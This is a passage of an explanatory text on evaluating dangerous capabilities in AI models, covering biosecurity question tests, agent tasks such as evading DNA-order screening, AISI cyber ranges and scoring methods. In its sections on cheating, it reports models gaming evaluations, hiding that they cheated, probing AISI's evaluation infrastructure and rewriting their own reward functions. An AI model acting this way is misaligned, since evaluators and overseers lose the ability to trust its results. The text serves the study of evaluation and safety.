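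Questions of this type are becoming less useful for telling models apart. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens of biosecurity concern. A score of 31 percent is above the median for experts who answered questions in their own areas. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored higher, from 48.3 to 61 percent, and the top five were within one point of each other.

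### Making something that a program can check

In an agent task, the model has to make something, and the evaluator examines the product. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tasks in biology and sets out seven principles for tests of this kind. The tasks should measure abilities that have both harmful and legitimate uses, run the model as an agent with tools, cover a diverse range of skills, and correspond to successive steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, preferably done by a program that checks what the agent made, and fast enough to keep up with new models. The test should also include a precisely described human baseline.

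Their own three tasks follow one path, from a sequence on a computer to physical DNA, although they don't cover every step of it:

- **Fragment Design:** the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could join together.
- **Screening Evasion:** the agent tries to design an order that would get past the checks DNA sellers use to spot dangerous sequences.
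- **Liquid Handling Robot:** the agent writes the code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid biologists to attempt the same tasks in up to five hours each. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming experience. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit, so a score of 0.33 doesn't mean a third of attempts succeeded.

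| Task | Average of human experts | Range of model averages | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this can be true only of the four models that have scores. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent. The weakest of the four scored models, Claude Sonnet 4, was only at the 54th percentile of the experts. On Fragment Design, three of the Claude models refused more than half of the samples, so their scores reflect only the cases they attempted.

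The expert scores may also be too low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated program, but the test required code, and several experts made programming errors. Their scores measure how well biologists do a biology task in a form that suits a language model. This isn't quite the comparison an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants, because an attacker could also use the dedicated program.

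Models did better at the tasks with well-documented methods than at Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established methods well but are weaker at conceptual leaps. Refusals complicate the comparison, since several strong models refused the hardest task. But the pattern mostly holds among the four models with scores on every task. Three of them did worst on Screening Evasion, and the fourth, Qwen3.5, scored the same on it as on the robot task. The human experts, by contrast, did about as badly on the robot task as on Screening Evasion.

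A program can check a product against a list of required properties, but it misses flaws that the list doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit, webcam pictures of the robot's deck, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model wrote the code. When the code wouldn't compile, the person pasted the error message back and asked for a revision, but changed nothing else. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA.

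The model succeeded more often with the real robot than in the simulation. The researchers suspect this is because the model didn't always check its code in the simulation, even though it had the tools to do so, while the person in the laboratory kept going until the code ran. A pass on the robot task is therefore better supported than most, because someone has tested the product in the physical world. But the person also supplied the equipment, the materials and a kit that was designed to work, so the experiments don't show how the model would do without them.

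Reflection AI ran two of the ABC-Bench tasks alongside its question-and-answer tests, which makes it possible to see whether models that know more also do more. For Beam, they don't line up well:

| Test | What the model has to produce | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | A selection of statements | 61% | 1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | A selection of statements | 52% | 3 (tied) |
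| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | A selection of statements | 48.5% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | A written answer | 37.9% | 8 |
| Fragment Design | DNA fragments | 82.1% | 11 |
| Screening Evasion | DNA fragments and a plan | 27.9% | 11 |

Beam ranked first on the pathogen questions but near the bottom on the agent tasks, so an evaluator who used only one of the two sets would have ranked it very differently from one who used only the other. The ranks exaggerate the differences somewhat, because many of the scores are close together and each agent task used only ten DNA sequences. GLM-5.2, by comparison, led on virology and passed every attempt at Fragment Design.

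Beam's low ranks on the agent tasks probably reflect unreliability more than missing knowledge. It passed 23 of 28 completed attempts at Fragment Design and solved each of the ten targets at least once. On Screening Evasion, its average rose from 27.9 to 51.6 percent when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each target. The higher figure is the relevant one for a user who can tell which attempt is best.

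The scores in the two tables shouldn't be compared, even for tasks with the same name. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for Fragment Design, while Reflection AI counted an attempt as successful only if it passed all four checks. Reflection AI also used a jury of three language models to score Screening Evasion.

### Keeping a long operation going

Each ABC-Bench task ends with one product, but a cyberattack on a company may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. To test models on such attacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its milestones run from initial reconnaissance to a takeover of the whole network, according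 to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Progress has been fast. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. AISI also found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. The number of steps a model completes therefore depends partly on how much computation the evaluators allowed.

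At the larger budget, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later checkpoint was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that estimates of what models can do may therefore need to change even when no company has released a new model.

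With only ten attempts, 3 successes could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes nearly one time in five by chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but the jump from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence that some version of the model can finish the attack is much stronger, because one legitimate success is enough to show it.

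AISI tested open-weight models on the same range in July 2026. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show partial progress and should be interpreted differently from the completed attacks.

### Partial progress and completion

Finishing "The Last Ones" supports the claim that a model can autonomously take a network of this kind from first reconnaissance to full control. Completing an average of 16 steps doesn't support a weaker version of that claim, because a model that reliably stops halfway never takes over the network, however many attempts it gets.

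Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole attack. Suppose that a model has the same probability of success at each of the 32 steps and that one failure ends the attack. With a 95 percent success rate per step (an invented figure), it would finish 0.95³², or about 19 percent, of its attempts. At 98 percent, it would finish about 52 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can often retry one that fails, but the example shows why a model can go from never finishing to finishing regularly without a large change in skill.

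Averages also hide differences between attempts. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the six-step gap between the models' averages comes from the three completed attempts, but an evaluator who saw only the averages would think that Mythos Preview typically got six steps further.

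Partial progress is better evidence about what a model could do for a person who already has some skill. If an attack stalls at step 17 because the model can't get past one obstacle, a user who can might be able to hand the rest back to the model. Some intermediate steps may also do harm themselves, for instance by giving the attacker passwords. CSIS similarly advises evaluators to identify the bottleneck a model removes and the human interventions that remain, as well as whether it completes an impressive task.

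An attempt that stops at step 17 gives almost no evidence about whether the model can do steps 18 to 32, because the model never reached them. Evaluators can test those steps by starting some attempts on a network where the earlier steps are already complete. Without such attempts, they shouldn't assume that the model can't do the later steps.

Completing a task is also limited evidence of competence. CyberScoop describes the ranges as small enterprise networks without defenders, so nobody watches the traffic, closes off the machines the model has entered or changes the passwords it has stolen. A model that finishes "The Last Ones" has shown that it can chain together a long attack, but a company with a competent security team would be a harder target, and the range doesn't measure how much harder.

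## Checking that a good score reflects the ability

A good score is evidence that a model has an ability only if a model without it would probably have scored worse. Even on well-designed tasks, a model without the ability might guess correctly, remember the answers, infer them from the listed options, cheat, or benefit from a lenient grader. Evaluators can check for each of these.

### Lucky guesses

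Suppose each question on a test has *m* options, and a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Blind guesses succeed one time in *m*, so the model's expected score *a* is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

Solving for *k* gives *k* = (*ma* − 1)/(*m* − 1). A score of 70 percent on four-option questions therefore implies that the model can answer (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60 percent, of them without guessing. For Zephyr-7B, which scored 65.5 percent on the WMDP biology questions, the figure is 54 percent.

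The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or has no idea, so it overestimates what the model knows when the model can rule out some of the options. Suppose a model knows only 40 percent of the answers but can eliminate two wrong options out of four on each remaining question. It guesses correctly on half of those and scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is 70 percent again. The formula still gives 60 percent, and we can't tell from the score alone that this is too high.

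A model can also miss a question it has the skills to answer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a method from educational testing that allows for this. It gives each question a slip probability *s*, the chance that someone with the required skills answers incorrectly, and a guess probability *g*, the chance that someone without them answers correctly. If *s* and *g* are the same for every question, the expected score is *k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*)*g*. The simple correction is the special case where *s* is zero and *g* is 1/*m*.

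Luck can also produce a high score on a short test. A model that guesses at random on 20 four-option questions averages 5 correct answers and gets 10 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. But if evaluators try 50 prompts and the model guesses independently with each, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt yields 10 or more. Evaluators should therefore choose the prompt using practice questions and then score the model on new ones. They should also report margins of error, which is far from standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

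Guessing matters much less when a model has to produce something specific. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model must find a secret string called a flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that all 14 models it checked tried to guess flags and that none succeeded.

### Answers that the options give away

People who write multiple-choice questions often take more care over the right answer than the wrong ones. For the student's blue tubes, the options might be "detergent left on the glassware reacted with the dye", "cold room", "old pen" and "wrong label". A model could answer correctly by choosing the longest option, without considering the experiment.

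To check whether a model can find the answer without the question, evaluators can show it only the options. With four options, its score should fall to about 25 percent. If it still scores, say, 45 percent, something in the options points to the answer. The options may be poorly written, but the model may also be using real knowledge, since a model that knows detergent turns the dye blue might recognize the one true statement in the list. Evaluators can tell these apart by rewriting the wrong options to be as detailed and plausible as the right one. They can also drop the options and ask for a written answer.

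### Memorized questions

A memorized answer can look just like one that the model worked out, so evaluators have to detect contamination by changing the questions.

Evaluators can check whether a good score reflects the ability by writing new questions and keeping them private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones. The two sets must be equally hard, which evaluators can check by testing people, or a model whose training ended before the published set appeared. Private questions can be used only for a limited time, because testing a model through a company's service sends the questions to that company.

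Evaluators can also reword published questions without changing the answers. If a model's score then drops sharply, the model may have memorized the original wording, or it may just be sensitive to wording. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically shifted scores.

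A more revealing test is to change the facts so that the answer changes. For example, an evaluator could add that the student used new, detergent-free glassware and accidentally put protein in the supposedly protein-free tube. A model that still blames detergent is probably repeating a remembered answer.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, turned out to have both contaminated questions and faulty grading. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each, the model reads a report of a real bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

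OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5 had been given the fixes and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks and then reviewed them by hand.

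OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. The tests for 35.5 percent of the problems required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions, and the tests for 18.8 percent checked features that the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description didn't give, so a correct fix that used a different name failed.

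The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 found difficult and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

Memorization can help a model get past faulty tests. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. A better programmer without that memory might have failed. A model could therefore score low on the benchmark despite real skill, or score high partly from memory.

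OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, but in 9.4 percent of tasks, human reviewers judged that the most common problem was tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. Models had scored as high as 80.3 percent, and if about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed some of them.

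### Graders that err in both directions

The effect of a faulty grader depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of answers that are really correct, *r* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

*a* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 15 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right 5 percent of the time scores about 19 percent, while one that is right 95 percent of the time scores about 86 percent. The grader's errors make the weak model look better than it is and the strong model look worse.

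Experts can estimate both of the grader's error rates by regrading a random sample of passes and failures. Evaluators who check only the passes will find the incorrect answers that the grader accepted but miss the correct answers it rejected, which are the more serious errors in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If *a* is the observed pass rate, *f* is the share of incorrect answers accepted, and *r* is the share of correct answers rejected, evaluators can estimate the true success rate as *p* = (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*). The estimate will be imprecise if the regraded sample is small.

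With coding tasks, evaluators can also hold back some of the tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see one set of tests but not a second, hidden set. Both weaker and stronger models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models did substantially worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

### Cheating on the task

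An agent with tools can find ways to score well that the evaluators never intended. CAISI searched the records of its agent tests in 2025 and found two kinds of cheating. Some agents obtained information they weren't meant to have. GPT-5, for example, solved three Cybench challenges by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Others satisfied the grader without doing the task. In a test that required models to exploit a particular software vulnerability, GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, which the grader counted as a successful attack.

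Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. CAISI objects to a model copying the published fix for an old bug because a programmer facing a new bug has no such fix to copy. But someone trying to make a weapon can read any published laboratory method, so a biology test that allows internet access may be more realistic than one that forbids it. Before the test, the evaluators should decide what the model may look up and state the rules in the prompt.

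Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a way to measure how much a shortcut inflates a score. An evaluator runs the same task with the shortcut available and again with it blocked, then subtracts the second score from the first. In their comparisons, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means the whole score came from the shortcut. One agent, asked to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers, got full credit by submitting the best published design, and its record showed no sign of an independent search. All of these comparisons involved tasks with a shortcut to study, so they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

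Evaluators have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, to find shortcuts they didn't anticipate. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. It found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 coding tasks with fixes tailored to the tests. Someone who read 50 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 59 percent chance of missing all five. Language models can search far more transcripts, but they also make mistakes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested an automated detector by planting correct answers in runs that the detector had previously cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs where nothing the agent had done could have produced the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 where the agent's code had produced it.

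The same detector found that a Claude Opus model did no real work toward the answer in 1 of the 22 tasks it passed, while a GPT model did none in 10 of the 21 it passed. Although the two models passed almost the same number of tasks, the Claude model's passes were much better evidence of ability.

Asking the model whether it cheated is less useful. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models didn't consistently admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore manually reviews the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. This makes the completed attacks on its cyber ranges more credible.

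### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported that cheating had prevented it from getting a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

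| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Scoring cheating attempts as failures underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while scoring them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule for outputs that aren't attempts at the task, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Discarding them could also bias the estimate upward if the model cheated most on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

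METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is a sensible fallback, though reasoning from a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it. To get a better measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

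### Whether cheating shows another dangerous ability

Cheating can invalidate a score and still demonstrate an ability the test wasn't designed to measure, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. How much ability it demonstrates depends on how hard the cheat was. Finding a walkthrough online takes little skill, while exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability takes a lot.

How often a model cheats is much weaker evidence of its ability. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't try it consistently more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on the details of training. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a cyber task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, so it is better evidence of what the model was inclined to try than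 of what it could do.

A model's disposition to cheat can still matter for the risk that it escapes human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The review treats this as evidence that models can behave this way, but considers it much less certain that they would under natural conditions. An evaluator who finds a serious cheat should therefore record what the model managed to do, then test that ability separately under controlled conditions.

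### Turning scores into estimates of ability

After removing these distortions, evaluators still have to infer ability from the remaining successes. They usually average results across questions, which treats every question as equally informative. According to Jo and Wilson, averaging follows classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, allows questions to differ. In its common form, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

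*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*cθ* − *b*)),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *c* measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *θ* and *c* are both 1, the model has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. A computer program finds the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Two models with the same average can get different ability estimates if one did better on the questions that separate models most sharply.

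METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. METR bases each task's difficulty on the time a human expert needs, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' results.

Item response theory still uses only right and wrong answers, and two models that pass every task may pass in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to use these differences. The researchers had language-model judges compare pairs of transcripts from tasks that the tested models had solved, then used the comparisons to predict those models' abilities on harder tasks. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error from a baseline that used only scores. In cybersecurity, the predictions got much worse when the researchers removed the models' tool use from the transcripts. The method also underestimated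 the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) when the researchers calibrated it on older models.

### Inferring several abilities from patterns of success

Most realistic tasks require several abilities, so a single failure doesn't show which one is missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing performance on tasks with different demands. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent must understand that the reward still exists, remember where it is, and navigate to it. If it fails but does well on other tests of memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

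The same reasoning works for the simulated laboratory. Suppose the dye problem requires both chemical knowledge and skill at operating the laboratory, and an evaluator initially gives the model a 50 percent chance of having each, independently. Suppose also that a model succeeds 90 percent of the time if it has every skill a task requires, and 10 percent of the time otherwise (all of these figures are invented). After the model fails the dye problem, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of each skill to about 36 percent. If the model then passes a task that requires only operating the laboratory, the probability that it has that skill rises to about 83 percent, while the probability that it has the chemical knowledge falls to about 17 percent, even though the second task didn't involve chemistry.

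Burden and colleagues give each ability a range of levels and specify how it combines with the demands of a task, including whether other abilities can compensate for it. They tested this on 68 agents from a competition set in a simulated 3D arena, using 69 tasks to estimate each agent's navigation, vision and any preference for turning left or right. They multiplied navigation performance by vision performance, because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see. Some agents in the middle of the rankings had noticeably different strengths in the two abilities. However, these agents were fairly simple and their tasks were well understood. Evaluators would find it much harder to list the abilities a language model needs to plan a cyberattack and say how they combine.

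### The theory behind every score

Jo and Wilson argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Even averaging the answers assumes that every question counts equally and that errors are random. But language models' errors are often systematic. A change in wording or in the surrounding instructions can push results in one direction, and most benchmarks phrase each question in only one way.

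One study tested how much the choice of theory matters by giving seven open-source models reworded questions from eight tasks and analyzing the same answers under four theories. The models' ranking was mostly the same whether it was based on averages or item response theory. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

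The other two theories estimated separate skills. One attributed poor performance at recommending movies to weak social reasoning alone. The other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, so it gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning. Both theories were applied to the same model answers, so the difference in scores came entirely from their assumptions.

Jo and Wilson discuss the objection that benchmarks are just practical tools for comparing models, which developers can use without defining capability. They accept this use but reply that it still involves assumptions, which cause trouble when people reuse the scores for other purposes. Dangerous-capability evaluations, for example, often use scores from tests that researchers designed to track scientific or coding progress.

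Another objection is that a benchmark should predict what happens in the real world, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. Jo and Wilson think evaluators need both accurate predictions and interpretable scores. Relying on prediction alone is especially difficult for severe harms, because there are too few examples to check the predictions against.

### Whether a fitted variable is a real ability

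The number a statistical model produces for each ability may not measure something inside the language model. One reason for doubt is that, as Burden and colleagues point out, adding new systems to the data can change an old system's estimated ability under item response theory. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the difficulty of the questions in advance. Burden and colleagues instead define abilities by the demands of the tasks, such as the greatest distance at which an agent can reach a reward.

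A fitted variable may also track something other than the intended ability. Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so a method that looks for a common cause behind many scores may mostly detect size. Kearns found this problem in methods that psychologists use to identify human abilities. In his proposed method, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original data better than an existing method based on the relationship between size and performance.

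This success supports a more modest interpretation, in which a fitted ability is a useful summary if it predicts results on new tasks, whether or not it corresponds to any single thing in the model. Its predictions may still be wrong for tasks unlike those in the data, which may include dangerous tasks that nobody can ethically run. An average can also hide an unusual strength, so evaluators should report results on individual tasks alongside any overall estimate.

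## Telling refusal apart from inability

Every method for estimating ability from scores needs answers, and a refusal provides none. A model that declines to say why the student's tubes turned blue may or may not know about the detergent. The refusal is evidence about this only if models that know the answer refuse at a different rate from models that don't. If both would refuse 90 percent of the time, a refusal should not change the evaluator's estimate.

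A high refusal rate is, if anything, weak evidence that a model is capable. Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On the dangerous prompts, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, refused only 41.1 percent of the time. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 46.9 percent, but this is no reason to think that GPT-5 knows less biology than the smaller model.

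A refusal is much better evidence about what the model tends to do when asked, and about the safeguards around it, than about what the model can do.

### Refusals, weak answers and blocked requests

In an explicit refusal, the model states that it won't help. Evaluators usually find these by searching for set phrases or by having another language model label each reply. Phrase searches can mistake other replies for refusals. For example, "I can't tell from these notes which fault it was" contains "I can't", but it is an admission of ignorance (or a reasonable request for better notes). An evaluator who counts it as a refusal discards a real failure.

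Partial or watered-down answers are harder to classify. The model might explain how the dye works but omit the cause, or name the cause but leave out the check. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a language-model grader that sorts replies into four groups: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal, and full refusal. The researchers used it on harmless requests, where a model has little reason to hold back. On hazardous requests, distinguishing "compliant but unhelpful" from "partial refusal" requires knowing why the answer is incomplete or vague, which the text often doesn't show.

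A filter is separate software that checks requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. If it blocks a request, the model never attempts the task, but if it blocks an answer, the model may have done the task perfectly. In either case, the evaluator may get an error code, a stock apology or nothing at all.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. Three Claude models returned empty replies, with no error message, in 67.8 to 78.6 percent of turns in multi-turn conversations. The researchers attribute this to filtering by the service, because the replies disappeared before reaching them. They are probably right, but they inferred this without seeing inside the service, and a lost connection or an exhausted token budget can also produce an empty reply. An evaluator can check by sending harmless questions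 of similar length through the same connection, since a technical fault should affect those too.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) labels a reply a refusal if the assistant says anywhere in it that it can't, won't or isn't allowed to do what the user asked, even if the full answer follows. In their test of harmful output, Jin and colleagues search the first 500 characters for refusal phrases. Marshall and colleagues have three language models vote on whether the reply contains the specific substance that the user requested. These rules can give opposite labels to the same reply, as some invented replies about the blue tubes show:

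| Reply | Refusal sentence anywhere | Refusal phrase in first 500 characters | Requested substance missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with lab work. That said, detergent residue can turn this dye blue." | Refusal | Refusal | Answer |
| "Odd colors have many causes. Ask your instructor." | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| "Take care with this dye. The likely cause is detergent residue." | Answer | Answer | Answer |

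The test for missing substance is clearly the best of these for checking whether dangerous information gets out, and the three graders agreed with one another on about 96 percent of replies. But in a test of ability, it counts inability as refusal when a model replies in generalities because it knows nothing specific.

Evaluators should put generic replies in a separate category and then test the same skill on a harmless problem. A model that gives specific answers about protein dyes but vague ones about pathogens is probably withholding an answer it could give, while a model that is vague about both probably can't do the task.

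The right way to score an empty reply depends on the purpose of the test. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer in their test of knowledge and as a successful refusal in their test of safeguards. Each convention makes sense for its own test, but together they make a heavily filtered model look both more ignorant and safer.

### Bounds on the missing answers

On a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model refuses 80 and answers 96 of the other 120 correctly. It scores 48 percent (96/200) if the evaluators count refusals as wrong and 80 percent (96/120) if they leave refusals out. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that persuasion tests have no common protocol for scoring refusals. It treats the lower kind of score as a description of the deployed model and the higher kind as a description of the model when it complies.

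An evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know the score the model would have had if it had attempted all 200 questions. Nobody has observed that score. The data are compatible with anything from 48 percent (96/200), if the model would have got all 80 refused questions wrong, to 88 percent ((96 + 80)/200), if it would have got them all right.

In general, let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the rest. The score on the full test then lies between

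(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

This range is as wide as the refusal rate *r*, which is 40 points here. Asking more questions doesn't narrow it unless the model refuses a smaller share of them. More questions do reduce sampling error, which the range doesn't include. With 200 questions, sampling error would extend the range by about 7 points at the bottom and 5 at the top.

A wide range can still be enough for some decisions. If the developer had decided in advance to add safeguards to any model that could score 40 percent, this model would need them even if it couldn't answer any of the refused questions. With a cutoff of 70 percent, the test would be inconclusive, and the developer would have to get the missing answers another way.

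### Why the answered questions aren't a fair sample

The 80 percent figure would be a good estimate for the whole test if the model had refused questions at random. But models refuse the questions that look dangerous, which are the ones the evaluator cares about most. Suppose that half of the 200 questions concern general laboratory skills and half concern hazardous work, and that the results break down like this (the numbers are again invented):

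| Questions | Refused | Answered | Correct | Accuracy when answered | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general | 10 | 90 | 78 | 87% | 78% to 88% |
| 100 hazardous | 70 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 18% to 88% |
| All 200 | 80 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 48% to 88% |

Three quarters of the answers come from the general half of the test, so the 80 percent score on answered questions mostly reflects general skill. If the model did as well on the refused questions of each kind as on the answered ones, it would score about 73 percent on the full test. Under the same assumption, it would score 60 percent on the hazardous questions, but the possible range is so wide that the test barely measures that ability.

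Even within the hazardous half, the questions the model answered may not be representative. It may have answered the milder ones, which could also be easier, making 60 percent too high an estimate. It may also have answered questions it didn't understand well enough to recognize as dangerous, which would make 60 percent too low. The scores don't show which effect is larger.

BioTIER provides evidence of this clustering. The four models that refused most often were all Claude models, and a single topic accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts they answered. A score based on those answers would largely measure knowledge of one topic.

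Comparing two models only on the questions that both answered is fair to both, but it doesn't show how capable they are on the dangerous material. Marshall and colleagues found that a model that refuses a lot tends to refuse nearly everything that a less cautious model refuses, as well as other questions. The shared questions are therefore roughly the ones that the more cautious model did not refuse.

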